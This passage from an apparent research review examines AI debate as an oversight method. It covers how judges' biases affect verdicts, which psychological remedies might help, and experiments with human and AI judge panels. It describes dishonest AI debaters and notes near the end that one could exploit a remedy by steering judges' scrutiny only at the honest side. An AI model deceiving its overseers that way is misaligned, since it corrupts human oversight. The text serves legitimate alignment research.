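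The experiment doesn't show whether switching sides helps a debater win, because the debates were decided by another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to be objective and given no character to play. Debaters won more often with this judge when they defended their own view. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the premise that lying convincingly is hard.

But Haiku may have had views of its own. It picked the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of repeated trials, regardless of who was arguing, and Carro and colleagues think its prior beliefs played a substantial part. AI models often learn from similar text, so Haiku may well have shared many of the debaters' moral views. If so, the debaters' own positions won partly because Haiku already agreed with them. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 judged single arguments without knowing which model had written them or what that model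 believed. It found the arguments that went against the writer's own view clearer and more relevant. The insincere arguments were therefore not obviously worse written, which also suggests that Haiku's views influenced its decisions.

A better test would show the same debates to people who hold the view described and people who reject it, then check whether, among those who hold it, debaters that switch sides win more often than debaters that keep to their own view.

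### Do the results fit the psychology?

Judges in these experiments behaved partly as the psychology predicts. Their first answers strongly influenced their final ones, and they accepted a dishonest case more readily when it agreed with them. Yet many who started out wrong changed their minds, which fits the evidence from survey experiments that arguments people dislike still persuade them.

The science topics were a mild test of disconfirmation bias. Edwards and Smith found no effect on the two issues their students knew and cared relatively little about. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose topics where they expected weak prior beliefs, and the judges' average confidence before reading was about 58 out of 100. A person who thinks nobody has confirmed a planet outside the solar system has probably never argued about it and would lose nothing by being wrong. People's general and specific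 answers matched only 67% of the time, compared with about 50% if the answers were unrelated, so many of them didn't have a settled view to defend.

The study is still relevant to oversight because many of the questions developers will want judges to decide are obscure, and people may bring weak, mistaken assumptions of this kind to them. The study suggests that judges with such assumptions are fairly open to correction. It can't show what would happen when the mistaken belief is part of a judge's politics or profession.

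Rahman and colleagues' judges had strong convictions about the pandemic, but not necessarily about each claim they judged. The best available evidence of how strongly they felt about a claim is their confidence in their first answer. After a debate, 61.5% of mistaken judges with low confidence changed to the right answer, compared with 50.0% of those with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those with high confidence. After a consultancy, the figures were 53.6%, 46.5% and 41.9%. Consultancy therefore corrected a slightly larger share of the most confident mistaken judges than debate did, although the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

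Disconfirmation bias would produce a decline with confidence, because people with strong convictions try harder to refute the other side. But Bayes' rule would also produce a decline in a reader who checked both cases equally, since a more confident person needs more evidence to change her mind. The final verdicts are not enough to tell these two explanations apart.

#### Reading times and objections

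Reading times and written objections could help distinguish them, as they did in the experiments on capital punishment. None of these three studies reports how long judges spent on each side's arguments, or sorts their objections by which side they attacked. Rahman and colleagues give only an average of about 11 minutes per task for both protocols, although judges read two cases in a debate and one in a consultancy. Carro and colleagues excluded people who finished the 2026 study suspiciously fast, but do not report how long the others spent on each debater. The only judge in the 2025 study was a model, so there were no reading times to measure.

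Rahman and colleagues did collect material that someone could analyse in this way. Judges had to write at least 50 characters in every round in response to what they had read, and explain their verdict at the end. Independent coders could sort these comments into objections and agreement, as Edwards and Smith's coders did, and then check whether each objection was sound. In the debates, judges could also choose which debater to question. If mistaken judges mostly sent their awkward questions to the honest debater, this would be fairly direct evidence that they were scrutinising the true answer harder. The judges asked these questions before they reached their verdicts, whereas Edwards and Smith's students listed their thoughts afterwards.

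## What makes a judge check both sides equally?

A biased judge overlooks flaws in the case she likes and raises spurious objections to the case she dislikes. A remedy may correct only one of these mistakes, and the two are not equally harmful. In the worked example about the supersonic aircraft, the judge with the false belief found the flaw in the dishonest case 20% of the time and wrongly discounted the honest case 30% of the time, so she was right in 14% of debates. A judge who checked both sides equally found the flaw 40% of the time and wrongly discounted the honest case 20% of the time, so she was right in 32%.

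If a remedy only makes the biased judge as fair to the honest case as the even-handed judge is, she will be right in 16% of debates (0.2 × 0.8). If it only makes her check the case she likes as hard as the even-handed judge does, she will be right in 28% (0.4 × 0.7). The numbers are invented, but the second remedy does more because a judge who starts out wrong mostly fails by missing the flaw in the case she likes, and being fairer to the other side doesn't help her find it.

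### Telling people to be fair, or to imagine the opposite result

Edwards and Smith told participants to separate the strength of an argument from their own opinion, but the participants were still biased. Because everyone received the instruction, the experiment can't show whether it reduced the bias.

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the 1979 capital punishment experiment with different instructions for different groups of students. They told one group to be as objective and unbiased as possible. They told another to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have given the same rating if the same study had found the opposite. Asking students to be objective made little difference. Students who imagined the opposite result rated the two studies much more evenly, and their views no longer seemed to polarise.

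A plausible reason is that most people think they are already being fair, so asking them to be fair gives them nothing new to do. Imagining the opposite result gives them a specific task. A death penalty supporter who reads that murder fell in states that adopted it has to picture the same comparison showing a rise. If murder had risen, he would have asked what else had changed in those states, and he can now ask the same question about the study he likes. The instruction therefore addresses the more serious mistake, which is accepting a favourable study without checking it. It can also expose some spurious objections to the other side's studies, since he may notice that he would never have raised them against his own.

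The evidence is limited because the students reported how far their own views had moved, and later work found such reports unreliable. The experiment also did not test whether readers who imagined the opposite found more real flaws, rather than just giving more similar ratings. Other support is mostly indirect. For example, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) found that a customer's suggested price influenced car experts less if they first had to think of reasons why it might be wrong. That is a similar strategy applied to a different bias.

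It is harder for a judge to imagine the opposite in a debate about a historical fact than with a study, because she can't easily picture the same evidence supporting the other answer. But she can do it for one piece of evidence at a time. If the dishonest debater gives an unsourced quotation from the manufacturer saying the crash happened on a test flight, she can ask whether she would have accepted an unsourced quotation saying it was a commercial flight.

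The opposing debater already helps by pointing out what is wrong with the case the judge likes. But the judge hears these objections from the side she disagrees with, whereas the students in 1984 thought of their own.

### Affirming the reader's self-worth

Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, tried to weaken the motive for defending a belief. In their account, a belief can be part of a person's identity, so evidence against it threatens her self-worth. If she has just thought about something else she values in herself, such as being a good friend, she should have less need to defend the belief.

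Cohen and colleagues' first experiment involved 72 undergraduates, 47 strongly in favour of capital punishment and 25 strongly against. The experimenter said the study was about memory. Half the students wrote about occasions when a trait they valued, such as their sense of humour, had made them feel good about themselves. The rest listed everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours. The researchers chose this dull task because students tend to turn almost any writing about themselves into self-affirmation.

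Each student then read a fictitious four-page scientific report that argued against their position. Supporters of the death penalty read, for instance, that murder rates were higher in 12 of 14 states after they adopted it. The report for opponents described the same methods with the opposite findings. Students who had written about a valued trait were more persuaded, and a second experiment had the same result.

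These two experiments show that affirmed people resist unwelcome evidence less, which is the less useful half of what a mistaken judge needs. They can't show that affirmation improved anyone's judgement, because the evidence was invented and nobody read a congenial report for comparison. The results would look the same if affirmation had only made people easier to persuade.

The third experiment is more relevant because its participants resembled an opinionated judge in an AI debate. Supporters and opponents of abortion rights read a debate between an advocate from each side. Affirmed participants were more critical of the advocate who agreed with them, and less confident in their own attitudes, than participants who had not been affirmed.

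However, *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (Lyons et al., 2022) brought together political studies by separate research teams, which consistently found that self-affirmation had little effect. The teams had used different affirmation tasks and measured different things, including policy attitudes and factual beliefs. Even if affirmation works in some settings, it should matter only for beliefs tied to a person's identity. A judge who wrongly thinks that supersonic airliners never flew probably has no such stake, so writing about her sense of humour won't make her look harder for a false quotation.

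### Having to justify a verdict

Accountability, or expecting to explain one's judgement to someone else, is supposed to make people look for weaknesses in their own position before their audience does. In their 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it does so only under fairly narrow conditions. People think more even-handedly if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will be accountable, if they don't know what their audience thinks, and if they expect to explain how they reached their judgement. If they know what the audience thinks, they tend to shift towards that view. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for ways to defend what they said.

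Opinionated judges fail one of these conditions because they hold their view before the debate begins. In the experiments on AI debate, they also stated that view beforehand so that researchers could measure any change. Stating it may have made them readier to defend it. Rahman and colleagues required all judges to explain their verdicts, so the effect of explaining is unknown. Accountability to developers could make matters worse if a judge knows what they believe, because she may add their mistakes to her own.

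Paying for correct answers is a more direct way to make people care about accuracy. Keller and colleagues' bonus of ten cents per syllogism had no detectable effect. But in four experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues (2023), 3,364 Americans judged whether political news headlines were true or false. Paying them for correct answers reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly by making them more willing to accept true headlines that suited the other party.

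The results may differ because people often suspect that an unwelcome headline is true but don't want to say so. Payment can overcome that reluctance, but it can't help people spot an invalid syllogism if they don't know how. Missing a hidden flaw in an AI system's argument is more like missing an invalid syllogism. Payment also appears to have corrected the less serious mistake, since people became fairer to the other side.

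Carro and colleagues did not test payment for accuracy, but people who questioned a consultant earned an average of £11.48 an hour, while those who read a debate and answered the same question again earned £16.93. This difference is another small reason to be cautious when comparing the two groups. In real use, developers could pay judges for accuracy only on questions with known answers. They could mix these in with the other questions so that judges couldn't tell which ones counted.

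### Judging the method before seeing the result

If a reader rates a study's method before she knows its result, she can't use the result to decide how strict to be. Michael Mahoney's *Publication Prejudices* (1977) shows why this might help. He asked 75 journal reviewers to assess manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported positive, negative, mixed or no results. Reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their own theoretical views.

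Rating the method first also prevents the double counting described in the section on rationality. A reader who has already recorded how much she trusts a study can't lower that rating because of the study's result and then treat the lower rating as her starting point.

Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested a similar precaution in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). Participants choosing between applicants for a stereotypically male job tended to decide that whatever qualifications the man had were the important ones. When participants had to commit to their criteria before learning each applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared. This suggests that early commitment can work when people bend their standards to fit a conclusion. It would not stop a reader from spending longer looking for faults after seeing an unwelcome result, so she should do all her checking before she sees the result.

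In an AI debate, the judge could see a neutral list of the types of evidence on offer, such as an accident report, a company statement and a newspaper article, and decide how much weight to give each before learning which side cites it. No experiment with AI debates has tested this, and a debater who helps to write the list could describe a poor source in reassuring terms. The method also doesn't help with arguments that have no evidence to list separately, because a judge can usually tell from the first sentence which answer an argument supports.

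### Putting both sides in front of the reader

People can't check both sides if they read only one. In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a discussion among AI characters would make people pay more attention to opposing views. Forty people aged 18 to 34 explored eight topics, including abortion, a universal basic income and whether schools should ban TikTok. For four topics, they used a system in which GPT-4 played several characters with different professions and viewpoints, who took turns arguing. For the other four, they used a search tool that showed arguments for and against in two columns. This was a harder test than a comparison with ordinary search results, because the search tool was designed to be balanced.

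An eye tracker recorded where participants looked, and they gave their opinions before and after each topic. The final analysis covered 37 people.

| | AI characters | Two-column search |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reading time on opposing views | 52.4% | 54.5% |
| Average movement away from initial view (weighted by confidence) | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The AI characters did slightly worse on both measures, though neither difference was significant. Participants could add and remove characters, and on average they chose about one fewer who disagreed with them than who agreed (p = 0.002). The reading-time figures hide this difference because they adjust for how many characters each participant chose on each side. Shi and colleagues also left out of the comparison any trials in which participants chose characters from only one side, which makes the AI characters look more balanced than they were in use.

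Shi and colleagues emphasise a "buffering effect". People who were generally more prone to confirmation bias looked less at opposing views, and the AI characters seemed to reduce this difference. But the evidence for the reduction is weak, with p-values of 0.085 for reading time and 0.15 for the number of times people's eyes rested on the text.

Their measure is also a problem for studying disconfirmation bias, because they treat spending longer on opposing arguments as a sign of openness. In Edwards and Smith's experiment, spending longer was a sign of the bias, because the extra time apparently went on thinking up objections. After the adjustment, participants in both conditions spent slightly more than half their reading time on opposing views, which could mean that they were curious, hostile or both. Sorting their thoughts into objections and agreement would have helped to show which.

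The freedom to choose is the more useful lesson for debate. A judge who reads a complete debate can't avoid the opposing case, but she can still choose which side to question. A protocol could require her to question both sides in every round, starting with the one she agrees with. This would at least make her look for a weakness in the case she likes, although she might ask only easy questions.

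### Panels of judges

A developer can also leave each judge's bias alone and try to cancel it out across several people. In the same study of scientific and technical topics, Carro and colleagues tested this by having people vote and by letting them discuss the debate.

#### Voting

Carro and colleagues simulated the voting panels using answers that people had already given. They put together 72 groups of three who had read the same debate and worked out how each group would have voted. In half the groups, most members held a true general view of the topic, and in the other half, most held a false one. The votes were counted once with equal weight and once with more weight for more confident judges.

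| | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, all groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Confidence-weighted votes, all groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Confidence-weighted, majority with true view | 72.2% | 86.1% |
| Confidence-weighted, majority with false view | 19.4% | 44.4% |

The rise from 45.8% to 65.3% is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but most of it comes from reading the debate. Carro and colleagues drew the groups from three experiments in which 324 people read debates, and the share of individuals with the right answer rose from about 48% to about 59%. On that basis, equal voting added about four points to a single judge's accuracy, and weighting votes by confidence added about three more. The last three points are a difference of two groups out of 72 (47 right instead of 45), so they may well be luck.

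The bottom row matters most for a judge who starts out wrong. When most of the group held the false view, voting barely helped. The group was right 44.4% of the time, compared with 44% for individuals with a false view judging alone.

#### Why the members' beliefs have to differ

As the supersonic example showed, a vote can't correct a false belief that most of the panel shares, because those judges make the same mistake together. The people in these experiments show how much this matters. After reading a debate, about 70% of those with a true general view chose the right answer, compared with about 44% of those with a false one. If three such people vote, and their remaining mistakes are independent, the majority will be right this often:

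| Members with a true general view | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| One | 54% |
| Two | 67% |
| Three | 78% |

When no member holds the true view, the panel does slightly worse than a single member would alone. Replacing one mistaken judge with one who holds the true view raises the panel's chance of being right by 13 points. Developers usually won't know which view is true, but they can ask judges for their views before the debate and avoid panels whose members all agree. This rules out the worst row of the table, but sometimes also the best one.

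Real judges reading the same debate would also share some mistakes unrelated to their beliefs, since a clever false argument may fool all of them. The table therefore probably overstates the effect of a vote.

Disconfirmation bias is another reason to choose judges with differing beliefs. People look for flaws mainly in arguments they dislike, so a panel with members on both sides should examine both cases, even if no single member does. But a vote shares only the judges' verdicts, so if one judge notices that a quotation from the manufacturer is false, the others never hear about it.

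#### Discussion

Discussion could solve that problem. Mercier and Sperber's theory that reasoning evolved for arguing with others also suggests that people should reason better in a group, where others check the arguments they don't check carefully themselves.

Carro and colleagues put 127 people into online chat rooms after the debate, with two to four judges in each and a neutral coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. After three to ten minutes of discussion, accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%. Only six people moved to the right answer and seven moved away from it, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100.

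In another version, 105 people each discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, an increase that could easily be due to chance, and their confidence rose by about five points.

Short chats may not give people time to compare their objections, and the procedure did not require them to name a flaw in the case they preferred. The judges also could not look anything up, so one who doubted a quotation could tell the others but could not check it. A better test of whether opposed judges can use each other's scrutiny would begin the discussion with each judge listing the flaws she had found in both cases.

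#### Panels of AI models

Carro and colleagues also built panels of three and seven AI judges. They instructed some judges on each panel to hold the true general view and the rest to hold the false one, with one side larger by a single judge. Some panels used only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. Others mixed five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each assigned a different set of demographic characteristics.

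Discussion among identical models produced conformity. In panels of three, 25.1% of judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree on one answer, 53.8% of minority judges changed theirs, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. This requirement lowered accuracy most in panels whose majority was right, from 92.6% to 81.9%.

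The next table shows how often a minority judge changed her answer during discussion when the judges did not have to agree, depending on whether her assigned view was true or false.

| Panel | True view, gave up the right answer | False view, adopted the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three identical models | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven identical models | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three different models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
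| Seven different models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In identical panels, minorities with the true view gave way more often than minorities with the false view, even though they were more confident on average. In mixed panels, minorities with the false view gave way more often. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, but slightly lowered that of identical panels of seven, from 50.9% to 48.1%. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

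Carro and colleagues had assigned opposed beliefs within the identical panels, so differing beliefs, though necessary for a panel to correct a shared mistake, are not sufficient. Copies of one model may have the same blind spots whatever opinions they are assigned, and so find the same bad argument convincing. The mixed panels differed in both the underlying model and the assigned characteristics, so it is hard to say what made them better. Carro and colleagues did not test voting among mixed panels, which might do better still because voting gives judges no opportunity to conform.

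### Which remedies have been tried on AI debates?

Researchers have tried only the panel methods with judges of AI debates. The other remedies come from experiments where the task was to judge studies, headlines, job applicants or arguments written by people.

| Remedy | Mistake it mainly corrects | Tested with judges of AI debates? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for fairness | Neither, reliably | No comparison |
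| Imagining the opposite result | Missing flaws in the congenial case | No |
| Self-affirmation | Both, in the original experiments | No |
| Accountability | Missing flaws, under narrow conditions | Judges explained verdicts, but no comparison |
| Payment for accuracy | Rejecting sound uncongenial claims | No |
| Rating the method first | Both | No |
| Voting | Neither, within a single judge | Yes, with groups formed afterwards |
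| Discussion | Both, in principle | Yes, with no gain for people |

Shi and colleagues' system is an intermediate case, because AI characters argued in front of people with opinions, but the participants were exploring a topic and had no true answer to find.

The psychological remedies were also designed for readers of fixed texts, whereas a debater can adapt to a remedy. If judges learn to ask whether they would accept the same evidence for the other side, a dishonest debater can urge them to ask this about the honest debater's case and never raise it about its own. For the check to be even-handed, the protocol has to give the instruction, and the judge has to apply it to both debaters.
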